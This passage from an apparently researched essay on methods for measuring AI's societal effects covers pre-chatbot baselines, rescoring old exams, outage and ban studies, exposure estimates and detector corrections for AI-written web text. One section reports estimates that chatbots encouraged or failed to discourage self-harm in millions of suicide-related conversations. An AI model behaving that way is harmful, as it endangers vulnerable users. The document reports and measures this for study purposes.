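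For adults, the closest equivalent is PIAAC, the OECD's survey of literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. Its first cycle ran between 2011 and 2018, and its second ran from September 2022 to August 2023, starting just before ChatGPT came out. This overlap probably had little effect on the results, because few adults had used a chatbot for long by mid-2023, and reading ability built over decades would hardly have changed in a few months. An interviewer was also present during the test, so secret use of AI is unlikely. However, PIAAC switched to tablets for the second cycle, and literacy had already stagnated or fallen in most participating countries since the first.

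The best instrument may be the long-term trend test in the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Children aged 9 and 13 take it with pencil and paper, and it has used many of the same questions since the 1970s (Carrillo, 2026, *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math*). The 13-year-olds took it in late 2019, between October and December 2022, and in late 2024. The 2019 test came before the pandemic and the 2022 test came too early for chatbots to have had much effect, so the series has a baseline for each. It reports only national results, and the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, warns against comparing them with those of the main NAEP test.

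The follow-up testing is less impressive. In February 2025 the US Department of Education cancelled the test for 17-year-olds. Education Week (2025) reported that April that the tests for younger children remained active, but later that spring the board cut their 2029 round because the department wanted savings. The next round is not until 2033. According to KQED, the board had to choose between lowering the quality of all its tests and running fewer of them well, and people close to the discussions feared that cheaper tests would no longer be comparable with those of 2024. The board chose to run fewer tests, which protected their quality but lengthened the gaps in the series.

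The National Assessment Governing Board also cut the national writing tests it had planned for 2032, according to K-12 Dive (2026). In May 2026 it restored some reading and maths tests but not the writing tests. Reading and maths are better covered, since children took the main NAEP test in early 2026 and results are due in early 2027, according to the board's *Assessment Schedule* (2026).

### Why 2020 to 2022 is a poor reference for schooling

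The years just before ChatGPT are a bad baseline for schooling, though they would normally be the natural choice. The pandemic closed schools and disrupted learning, and it was still affecting students when chatbots arrived.

The estimated effect of chatbots on PISA maths scores depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline. The OECD average barely moved between 2003 and 2018, fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, and fell by another 9 by 2025. Suppose a researcher estimates what the 2025 score would have been without chatbots by extending an earlier trend from the 2022 score. The trend from 2018 to 2022, a fall of 3.75 points a year, predicts a further loss of about 11 points. The actual loss was 9, so chatbots would appear to have helped slightly. The flat trend from 2003 to 2018 predicts no further loss, so all 9 points would look like damage. The damage would look larger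 still if the researcher expected pupils to make up lost ground once schools reopened.

A longer pre-period rules out some mistakes, though it doesn't settle which of these is right. The six rounds before the pandemic make clear that a 15-point fall was extraordinary, so a researcher can avoid treating it as a normal trend. Nobody could tell that from the 2018 and 2022 rounds alone. In reading, the longer record shows that scores peaked around 2012 and were falling years before either the pandemic or ChatGPT. But no record from before 2020 can show how quickly pupils would have recovered, because nothing like the pandemic had happened in those years.

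The PISA results give little support for using the length of each country's school closures to subtract the pandemic's effect. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, yet its reading scores fell by about 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Colombia and Costa Rica closed theirs for around 20 weeks in the first half of 2020. Reading scores fell by about 9 points in Colombia and did not change significantly in Costa Rica. Some of the damage may have come from habits that outlasted the closures. Across OECD countries, the share of fourth-grade pupils who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

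The pandemic's effects can even resemble the pattern one would expect from AI. In the long-term trend results released in 2026, 9-year-olds improved in reading and maths, and 13-year-olds showed no significant improvement. This could be an early sign of harm from AI, since older children use chatbots more, or it could be an effect of school closures. The 13-year-olds were in second or third grade when schools closed in 2020, while the 9-year-olds were about four and started school after most classrooms had reopened. Either cause would make the older group do worse, so the test scores alone aren't enough to separate the two.

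### Records that organisations kept for their own reasons

Companies, hospitals and courts often measured things continuously for years because their work required it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) used logs from ALEKS, an American platform for learning maths, that show how long students spent on each problem. The logs go back to 2015, which gives a baseline of more than seven years, nearly five of them before the pandemic. ALEKS also records whether students took each of its college placement tests under supervision, so it passes the fourth check better than almost any other large dataset. Adding AI hints or tutoring to the learning modules or the placement test would have changed the instrument, but the platform's owner didn't do so.

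The platform's data on how much students remember are weaker. They begin only in the third quarter of 2020, so the whole baseline period falls in the pandemic. The software also picks most test questions to suit each student, which makes averages hard to compare over time. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore used only the one question in thirty that the software assigns at random, which reduced the supervised sample to 6,698 answers. The data are available on request, but four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and outsiders need the company's cooperation to repeat the analysis.

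Hospital quality registries often record outcomes for individual doctors, such as the share of colonoscopies in which a specialist finds polyps. These figures describe the doctor's unaided performance until the hospital introduces AI, after which they describe the doctor and the software together. To compare doctors' current unaided performance with the old figures, the hospital would have to switch the software off for a random sample of procedures or test its doctors separately.

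Hospitals can log the use of their own AI tools, but they have no record of a patient who asked a chatbot for a diagnosis and stayed at home. Lai and colleagues point out that studying such cases would require AI companies and health services to link their data, which raises serious privacy problems. Courts are more promising because they already keep detailed case records. Lai and colleagues suggest comparing how often defendants won acquittals by arguing that a recording was fake, before and after generative AI made that argument more plausible. Courts could also ask the parties in each case to declare whether they used AI.

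### What people recorded and what they didn't

Fraud is among the better-recorded harms to information, but setting a baseline for it still takes care. Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from about $4.2 billion in 2020 to about $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released, so the baseline needs to be a trend over several years. Many victims never report their losses, and the reported total can rise just because more of them start to. AI's part is probably easiest to measure in cases where a criminal imitated a relative's voice or face, since the victim can usually find out afterwards whether the call was real. It is much harder to tell whether AI wrote a phishing email.

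The dates in retraction databases are misleading. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers, so a chart of retractions by year would show a huge spike just after ChatGPT's release, even though most of those papers came out before it. Researchers should count retractions by the year the paper was published, but counts for recent years will still be too low, because editors haven't yet found most of the bad papers. The count also depends on how hard editors look. Figures for rejected papers would help researchers account for this if publishers released them.

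Influence campaigns, in which governments or other groups covertly try to sway opinion, are much harder to count, because nobody knows what share of them the existing case studies cover. If investigators find twice as many in 2027, it may be because there are more campaigns or because investigators have become better at finding them. Lai and colleagues call for studies that pool the old cases, which could at least establish how large the known campaigns were and how many people they reached.

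General trust falls in between. The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1972 whether most people can be trusted, and the question has barely changed. But the survey moved from face-to-face interviews to mostly online questionnaires in 2021 because of the pandemic, and people may answer differently without an interviewer present. The larger problem is that a fall in trust has many possible causes. Lai and colleagues argue that a baseline would have to record people's reasons for distrust as well as its level, and very few surveys did that before 2022.

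### Sources that are closing

Some records that would pass the other checks are becoming hard to get or have stopped growing. One example is wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use words in about 40 languages, built from sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, Twitter and Reddit. Its creator, Robyn Speer, announced in September 2024 that she would not update it again, saying that AI-generated text had polluted the web and that Twitter and Reddit had stopped giving away their data on conversational writing. The last version covers language up to about 2021.

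That makes wordfreq a clean baseline, but there is nothing to compare it to. Speer wanted to describe how humans use language, so for her purpose AI text was contamination. A 2026 edition full of AI text would have been what other researchers needed to detect a change in what people read, provided it drew on the same sources in the same proportions. Another team could now repeat the count for Wikipedia, but probably not for Twitter or Reddit.

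Twitter, now called X, ended free access for researchers in 2023, and few could now afford to repeat the study of tweets about the weather. Reddit began charging heavy users the same year, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. European law gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but only to study certain risks, which may not cover long-term tracking of how people write.

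Web archives are also losing access to sites. Many publishers now block Common Crawl because AI companies train models on its data, and in August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages. Saved text remains available, but later crawls will contain fewer of these sites, so web pages could appear to change just because some publishers have left the sample. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only sites that appear in both early and late crawls, though sites that still allow crawling may differ from those that don't.

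Some people are trying to preserve the records that survive from before AI. The programmer John Graham-Cumming runs a website that lists collections of text and other material from before the spread of generative AI. He named it after low-background steel, made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists salvaged from sunken ships because newer steel was slightly radioactive. The list includes a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and the archive of public code that GitHub stored in an Arctic mine in 2020. These collections preserve text well, but most of what people could do without AI in 2020 never went into an archive.

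## Rebuilding a baseline that nobody recorded

A school that never tested how well its pupils could argue in 2019 may still have their essays. A hospital may have kept videos of procedures from before it bought AI software. Researchers can score such material today to approximate the missing measurement. If no such material survives, they have to rely on people who still avoid AI, on moments when AI stops working, or on memory. These substitutes need assumptions that a real baseline wouldn't, but researchers can usually check some of them.

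### Scoring old work today

It is better to have the same judges score old and new work together, without knowing which is which, than to rely on the marks teachers gave in 2019 alone, because marking standards may have changed since then.

In *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, Jones, Wheadon and colleagues did this with A-levels, the exams that many school leavers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take before university. They obtained 66 graded scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012. They retyped the questions, removed the marks and had one researcher rewrite every answer, so that typeface and handwriting wouldn't reveal the date. Twenty doctoral students in mathematics then compared two answers at a time and chose the better mathematician. A statistical model turned their 5,000 choices into a single scale. People are more consistent when they compare two things than when they score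 one against a list of criteria, and a judge who only compares can't be harsh or lenient.

Candidates with a grade B in 1996 or 2012 performed at about the same level as candidates with a grade E, the lowest pass, in the 1960s. The study found no decline between 1996 and 2012, and the 2012 scripts scored slightly higher. But that comparison used only 24 scripts, and the margin of error allowed for a decline nearly twice as large as the measured improvement.

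The method fails if the judges can tell old work from new. Jones and colleagues asked their judges afterwards what they thought explained any differences in difficulty, and none suggested that the study was about standards over time. A study of AI could also ask judges to guess the year of each item. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed. The risk is particularly high with video because newer cameras produce sharper pictures, which can give away the year and also make a tumour easier to find.

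Differences between the tasks are harder to deal with. Judges may prefer a complete answer to an easy question over half an answer to a hard one, which would favor the year with the easier exam. To check for this, Jones and colleagues wrote full-mark answers to every question and had the judges compare those. The 1960s papers came out ahead again, so this preference probably hadn't distorted the result. But since even full-mark answers to the later papers looked like the work of a worse mathematician, part of the apparent decline may come from what the exams asked rather than what the students could do. A university that has set the same essay question since 2015 could avoid this problem.

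How the old work was chosen also matters. The A-level study picked scripts by grade, so it measured the standard of work each grade represented. To find out whether students themselves have changed, researchers would need a random sample of all the scripts from each year. Archives are rarely random, because teachers keep the best essays and companies keep the code that still works. If the school still has its full list of marks from 2019, it can check whether the surviving essays scored above that year's average. The 2026 essays should come from supervised classes, because essays written with a chatbot's help wouldn't show what students can do on their own.

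Even a perfect archive can't show how people at the time would have judged the work. Today's judges apply today's values, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, and people who read AI-assisted prose all day may have come to expect its polish or to dislike it. Using an AI model as the judge could make the problem worse, since it may score writing like its own more highly.

### Letting people who avoid AI stand in for the past

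Ecologists often lack old records too. To predict what warming will do to a forest, they may compare cool sites with warm ones and assume that the cool sites will come to resemble the warm ones, a method called space-for-time substitution. The equivalent for AI is to treat people who don't use it as a stand-in for the whole population in 2022.

Space-for-time substitution, which compares different places instead of following one place over time, can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Reconsidering space-for-time substitution in climate change ecology* (Evans, Adler and colleagues, 2025) describes tree-ring data from ponderosa pines, which grow faster at warm sites but slower in unusually warm years. Comparing sites would suggest that warming helps the trees, while the record of each tree suggests the opposite. The substitution works only if temperature alone causes the difference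 between sites and the forest adjusts as fast as the climate changes. Neither is likely for a long-lived tree, since trees at warm sites may have adapted over many generations.

Something similar could easily happen with programmers. If the most skilled programmers took up AI first, heavy users would outperform people who avoid it, even if every heavy user were slowly getting worse. The effects may also lag behind exposure, so the effects of three years of heavy use may be a poor guide to the effects of ten.

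Comparing sites can sometimes show how they changed over time. *Space-for-time substitution can predict grassland biodiversity dynamics* (Neuenkamp and Saiz, 2025) summarises a study of 150 German grasslands over 11 years. Plant and arthropod diversity was lower at more intensively farmed sites. It also fell over time where farming intensified, but this change was smaller than the difference between sites. Neuenkamp and Saiz suggest that farming had changed less within sites than it differed between them, and that some of the effects had yet to appear. A researcher who used the difference between sites to estimate the loss over those 11 years would have got the direction right but overestimated the amount.

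People who avoid AI differ from those who use it. In February 2026, 51% of American adults said they never used chatbots, including 77% of those aged 65 and over and 34% of those under 30 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). Non-users most often gave lack of interest as a major reason (60%), followed by worries about privacy (54%) and accuracy (45%). Researchers can match users and non-users by age, but matching them by how much they trust what they read is much harder, and that trust could affect how well they check information.

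The group is also shrinking. About a third of American adults used chatbots in 2024, according to The Next Web (2026), so the share who don't has fallen from about two-thirds to about half. A shrinking group's average can change even if none of its members do. Suppose 100 people avoid AI, and half score 110 on a reading test and half score 90, for an average of 100. If 30 of the better readers start using chatbots, the average of the remaining 70 falls to about 96. People who avoid AI would then appear to be getting worse at reading.

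Paying people to work without AI doesn't fully solve the problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 57 experienced programmers that randomly determined whether they could use AI on each task. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. It concluded that its results probably understated how much AI speeds up programmers. A study of lost skills would have the same gap in its sample, because the people who depend most on AI would be the least willing to be tested without it.

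Researchers can at least check whether the two groups already differed before AI, for example in their 2019 school grades. If heavy users were as far ahead then as they are now, AI probably isn't the reason for the gap. Following both groups over time is better, but it requires data from more than one date.

### When AI suddenly becomes unavailable

An outage or a ban shows how people work without AI today, which may differ from how they worked before it existed. If a programmer is 30% slower than usual during an outage, she may have lost skill, or AI may have been making her faster than she was before. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how fast she worked before she started using AI.

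*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) discusses a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI tool that suggested replies during live chats. With the tool, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The tool occasionally broke down for a few minutes to a few hours, and the researchers compared chats during those outages with the agents' chats from before they had the tool.

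The agents seemed to have learned from the AI's suggestions. During outages one month after they started using AI, they were hardly faster than before. During outages after three months, they handled chats noticeably faster, even without suggestions. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely showed this improvement.

The size of the gain is doubtful. Chats were about 10% to 15% shorter than before when the tool was working, and 15% to 25% shorter when it wasn't. Agents are unlikely to have gained more when the tool was down, so the chats during outages may have been easier. Outages were also rare and not random, and the length of a chat doesn't show whether the customer's problem was solved. Tsipursky calls this evidence only suggestive compared with a long randomised study of retained skill, and notes that it comes from one kind of work at one firm.

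Bans affect more people at once. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban later that month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, comparing Italians with Austrians and French people before and after the ban began. In the first two working days, Italians who belonged to an organisation became about 50% less likely to publish a release, meaning a finished version of their software. Their output then recovered. The researchers suspected that people had spent those two days finding ways round the ban.

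Kreitmeir and Raschky changed their conclusion when they revised the study. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used data on over 36,000 people, added Spain and counted a wider range of activity. They now found that the ban had no significant effect on the overall amount or quality of output. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Experienced users resolved somewhat fewer reported problems.

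The two versions measured different things, so a 50% drop and no overall effect are compatible. Only about 2.4% of users publish a release on a given day, so a small absolute change looks large as a percentage. Neither version provides much evidence about lost skill, because ChatGPT was only four months old and the revised analysis covered just four working days of the ban. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, and a jump in searches for software that disguises a user's location indicates that many Italians probably got round the block. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of ChatGPT and software development, adds that such a short period may miss wider effects, because programmers design, write and test software in repeated cycles.

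Any short withdrawal also disrupts people's routines. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to keep a diary while they went without chatbots for four working days. Some put tasks off until the study was over. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails decided they didn't have to be perfect. Others misjudged how long their work would take. Measuring their output that week would have shown a drop, but Oh and colleagues argue that such gaps reflect work arranged around AI and shouldn't be read as a decline in skill. All ten participants, however, said that AI had got in the way of developing skills.

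People may also try less hard without AI. This could partly explain why, in the second trial by Liu and colleagues, participants who had asked the chatbot for answers did worse after losing access to it than they had on their own at the start.

A longer, planned withdrawal could help separate these explanations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI for either two weeks or a single day. The one-day break made the control group's experience more like the other group's and was meant to prevent uneven dropout. The same design could include a paid, supervised test on the first day and again after two weeks. A gap that closed within a few days would point to disrupted routine, while one that lasted would be more worrying. But people practise while they are without AI, so a skill that had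 declined might recover during the study. The experiment also left out anyone who felt unable to give up AI, because all participants had agreed to do so for $40 a week.

### Asking people what things were like

If nothing else is available, researchers can ask people who were there. People don't remember gradual change reliably, partly because their sense of what is normal shifts over time, but fisheries scientists have worked out which questions they answer best.

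*Matching Fishers' Knowledge and Landing Data to Overcome Data Missing* (Damasio, Lopes and colleagues, 2015) compared the memories of 82 Brazilian fishers with records of what boats had brought ashore. The fishers overestimated their average catch of nearly every species but did better at ranking species from most to least common. They also said that catches had not changed between 2003 and 2013, which matched the records. People can overestimate their catches and still be right about the change if they exaggerate both years by the same amount.

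Comparing a remembered past with a measured present is risky because any exaggeration of the past looks like a decline. *How does the accuracy of fisher knowledge affect seahorse conservation status?* combined interviews and logbooks from a seahorse fishery in the Philippines. The interviews implied a historic decline that didn't appear in the more recent logbooks, and its size depended on how much the researchers assumed that fishers exaggerated. Assuming no exaggeration produced the steepest decline and the highest estimate of extinction risk.

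One way to correct for errors in memory is to also ask people about something that was recorded. Suppose teachers remember that 20 pupils in a class of 30 could write a clear argument in 2019, and a test today finds that 15 can. The same teachers remember 24 pupils passing that year's exam, but the school's records show 20. They overestimated the passes by 20%. If they overestimated the writing by as much, the true figure for 2019 was about 17, and the fall is fewer than two pupils instead of five. Nobody can be sure that the two errors are equal, so it would be fairer to report a fall of between two and five pupils.

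The wording of the questions matters too:

- **Tie the question to a dated event.** For *What can be learned from fishers’ perceptions for fishery management planning?*, researchers in Madagascar asked about catches around the time of a destructive cyclone in 2009. A teacher could think back to the last class before schools closed in 2020.
- **Ask about extremes.** The same researchers asked about great catches, because people remember very good and very bad ones better than typical ones.
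- **Keep the unit of time the same.** In Thailand, *Reporting time period matters* found that fishers who reported their catch per day or per haul gave higher annual totals than those who reported over longer periods.
- **Mix up the order of the years.** Damasio and colleagues asked about 2003, then 1993, then 2013, to discourage people from telling a story of steady decline.

None of this helps much if people have a reason to slant their answers. *An approach to assess data-less small-scale fisheries*, a study of rivers in the Congo basin, warns that fishers may adjust their figures to qualify for subsidies or to fit a story their community tells, such as that an oil spill ruined the fishery. "Chatbots ruined my students' writing" is a similar story. It would be sensible to ask teachers about their students' writing before mentioning AI, and to ask several who taught the same classes. If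 their accounts of the same year differ widely, the average isn't very reliable.

### Starting late

The remaining option is to start measuring now and accept that part of the change may already have happened. Suppose a group's average score on an unaided test was 100 in 2022 and falls by two points a year. A study that begins in 2026 will find a loss of eight points by 2030, half of the true loss of 16 since 2022.

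The half depends on the decline being steady. The same total loss could leave very different traces:

| Course of the decline | Score in 2022 | Score in 2026 | Score in 2030 | Loss found by a study begun in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points a year throughout | 100 | 92 | 84 | 8 |
| Complete by 2024 | 100 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Starts in 2026, four points a year | 100 | 100 | 84 | 16 |

If scores had stopped falling by 2024, the study would show a flat line, and researchers might report that AI had done no harm. The data would support only the claim that scores had not fallen since 2026.

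A study can be honest about this by giving bounds, meaning the smallest and largest losses that fit what is known. The total loss is the part before the study plus the part during it:

S₂₀₂₂ − S₂₀₃₀ = (S₂₀₂₂ − S₂₀₂₆) + (S₂₀₂₆ − S₂₀₃₀)

In the steady case, the study measures the last part as eight points, but S₂₀₂₂ is unknown. If the highest possible score is 120, the 2022 average can't have been above that, so the total loss is at most 36 points. If the 2022 average was below 84, scores rose overall. If we assume that scores didn't rise between 2022 and 2026, the loss was at least eight points. If re-scored essays put the 2022 average between 94 and 104, the range narrows to between 10 and 20 points. If the study reports both ranges, a reader who distrusts the essays can use the wider one. These bounds describe how far scores fell, whatever the cause.

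Evans and colleagues similarly recommend calculating ecological forecasts under opposite assumptions about the process nobody has measured. For AI, an analyst could first assume that all the damage happens within a year of adoption, then that it builds up evenly over ten years. If both calculations lead to the same decision, the analyst may not need to find out which assumption is right.

Researchers can still get a true baseline for some people. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 21% of people who never used chatbots said they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. That is about one in ten American adults, and researchers could test them before they start. Schools could also keep a random sample of supervised work each year, with the questions and marks attached. Jones and colleagues had no scripts from the 1970s or 1980s, so they couldn't tell when in those decades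 the decline had happened.

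## Measuring how much AI is in use

A baseline can show that something has got worse, but blaming AI also requires knowing how much people used it. Suppose a country records 100 cases of some harm from chatbots in one year and 200 in the next. If chatbot use doubled, each conversation was as risky as before, and if it tripled, each conversation became safer. The harm doubled in both cases, but a regulator would need to know whether the chatbots had become riskier or people were just using them more.

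Slow harms also depend on how long people have used AI. Suppose 100 people use it in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, after which nobody else starts. If everyone loses some skill after two years of use, 100 of the 400 users have lost it by the third year and all 400 by the fifth. The harm per user quadruples even though the AI hasn't changed. A count of current users is therefore a poor measure of exposure while use is growing fast, because most users are new.

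### What incident counts measure

Trends in the number of incidents in public AI databases depend on how often AI causes harm, how widely people use it, how long reports take to appear and how much the media cover incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what such counts show on their own. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

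The researchers compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which mostly collects news stories. The database had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The researchers used the same rules to sort each month in each source into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". Over 85 months, the phases matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

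Much of the disagreement came from 46 months in which the database had no incidents. The rules counted this as a phase but never assigned it to the state's data. In the other 39 months the sources agreed 13 times, slightly more than the eight or so expected by chance but far too few to guide policy. Slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation.

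Mileage figures were available for four of the years. Over that period, the number of incidents in the database stayed about flat, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. The evidence for a fall is weak, though, because a trend at least that steep would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the rate were constant.

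Most kinds of AI have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the researchers had to estimate exposure from the popularity of eight programs on GitHub. Reported incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for this estimate and for media attention, the researchers dated the start of the rise to March 2022. The finding held when they changed the model's settings. But popularity among programmers is only a rough guide to how many people make deepfakes, and an even rougher one to how many use them to hurt someone.

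### Classifying trends by harm and exposure

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose estimating exposure and harm separately and then naming the combination:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

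If the data can't establish either trend, the result is "unclassifiable", which is where cyberattacks and deepfake scams ended up.

Their main example is conversations in which Americans talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimate about 4 million of these in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them respectively. Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the rate of harm fell from 60% to 33%. The trend therefore counts as "mitigating", even though there were about 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

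This result depends largely on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, which they took from OpenAI's account of how its models handled difficult conversations. The fall in harm per conversation is therefore the improvement OpenAI reported, applied to every chatbot. When they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, the probability was 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

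Incident databases were little help here. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that summarised a widespread problem, one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports.

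### Surveys, logs and registration dates

Surveys are the easiest way to measure exposure, but a change in wording can affect the results more than a year of real growth. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The share of firms reporting AI use jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. A researcher who missed the change could mistake the jump for a surge in exposure and not understand why no harm followed. Firms' answers to the old question were at least consistent with their earlier plans. About 9% of firms said in early 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and adoption in June matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026).

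Estimates of AI use also depend on what is counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. According to TechInformed, a third survey implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be roughly right, because a firm with 10,000 employees counts once in the first and 10,000 times in the third, even though many of those employees may never use AI.

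Employers and workers may also have different AI in mind. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares employer and worker surveys across Europe. Slovenian firms reported about as much AI use as German and Austrian firms, but Slovenian workers reported about half as much as German and Austrian workers. Some AI runs in the background, where employees don't see it. Elsewhere, workers reported more use than their employers did, probably because they had started using chatbots on their own.

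People may also hide their use. In a survey described by the University of Chicago, about 60% of students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Other students who were asked to explain the gap mostly mentioned shame and a fear of seeming incompetent. But students may overestimate how many of their peers use AI, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

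Undisclosed AI use can make a real harm look small. Suppose 90 of 100 students use AI, each scores ten points lower as a result, and only 60 admit to using it. The 40 who say they don't use it include 30 who do, so that group's average is 7.5 points lower than it would be without AI. A study comparing the two groups would find a gap of 2.5 points instead of 10.

Usage logs don't depend on people remembering their AI use or reporting it honestly, but a chatbot company's logs include only people who use its chatbot. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare relying on such logs to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Browsing records can also include people who don't use the chatbot. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used records from 2021 to 2024 that cover everything a household did online on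 a given computer, including before it first used AI. The records miss anything people did on other devices, and the sample had too few young and middle-income households.

Account registration dates help establish when exposure began, and Strömberg and colleagues had teachers tell students to check their own. But people may register months before they start using a tool seriously, which would make any harm appear to build up more slowly than it does.

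These sources contain little information about what Parikh and colleagues call ambient exposure, the contact with AI that people have whether or not they choose to use it, for example through the web pages they visit. To measure it, researchers have to look for AI-generated writing in the text people read.

### How much of the web is AI-written

Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 web pages, a random 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and flagged every page that scored at least 0.2. The flagged pages include those that people wrote and AI substantially edited.

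The detector flagged 35% of the pages published after ChatGPT's release but only 10% of the July 2026 snapshot, because the snapshot also includes older pages. If the detector wrongly flags about 1% of those older pages, then new pages make up about 26% of the snapshot, since 0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1% is roughly 10%.

That calculation assumes that new pages with a publication date are like new pages without one. Only 10% to 15% of pages had a date in their code, so the 35% comes from a small and unrepresentative part of the snapshot. But Dolezal and colleagues found the same figure for newly published websites in the Internet Archive, which makes it more believable.

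A third denominator gives a higher figure still. The marketing agency Graphite looked only at articles and listicles with publication dates, and found that AI had written most of the text in about half of the new ones. That share has barely moved since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. Over the same period, the share of all .com pages that Pew flagged rose from 5.5% to 9.4%. These results can both be true, because if half of new articles are AI-written every year, AI text will keep accumulating on a web that people mostly wrote.

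The right denominator is new pages for a study of how people write now, and all pages for a study of what someone would find on a random page. Neither is ideal for measuring what people read, because a page that nobody visits counts as much as one with a million readers.

Pew also ran 62,370 of the pages through the same company's commercial detector, Pangram 3.3. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages showed no signs of AI. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. The detectors also gave similar overall percentages, but Pew had chosen the cut-off of 0.2 partly to make them match.

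### Correcting for detector error

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-written. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it catches. The pages it flags are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true share:

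true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Old pages give the detector's false positive rate, which averaged about 1.07% on .com pages from 2021 and 2022. In early 2026 the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages. If it catches 90% of AI text, the true share of AI pages is (9.35 − 1.07) ÷ (90 − 1.07), or about 9.3%. If it catches only 70%, the share is about 12%.

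At 90% sensitivity, the correction hardly changes the early 2026 figure, because the false alarms and the missed pages almost cancel out. It changes the trend much more. The flagged share was 1.63% in early 2023, so without the correction, AI writing appears to have grown almost sixfold by early 2026. But most of the pages flagged in 2023 were false alarms. Subtracting 1.07 percentage points from both figures leaves 0.56% and 8.28%, a nearly fifteenfold increase. This ratio doesn't depend on the sensitivity, as long as the sensitivity stayed the same.

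The same calculation is much less reliable for government websites, because Pew sampled so few of them. Multiplying the published percentages by the number of pages gives approximate counts:

| Period | .gov pages sampled | Share flagged | Approximate number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 431 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Late 2024 | 545 | 1.72% | 9 |
| Late 2025 | 509 | 1.40% | 7 |
| Early 2026 | 669 | 0.76% | 5 |

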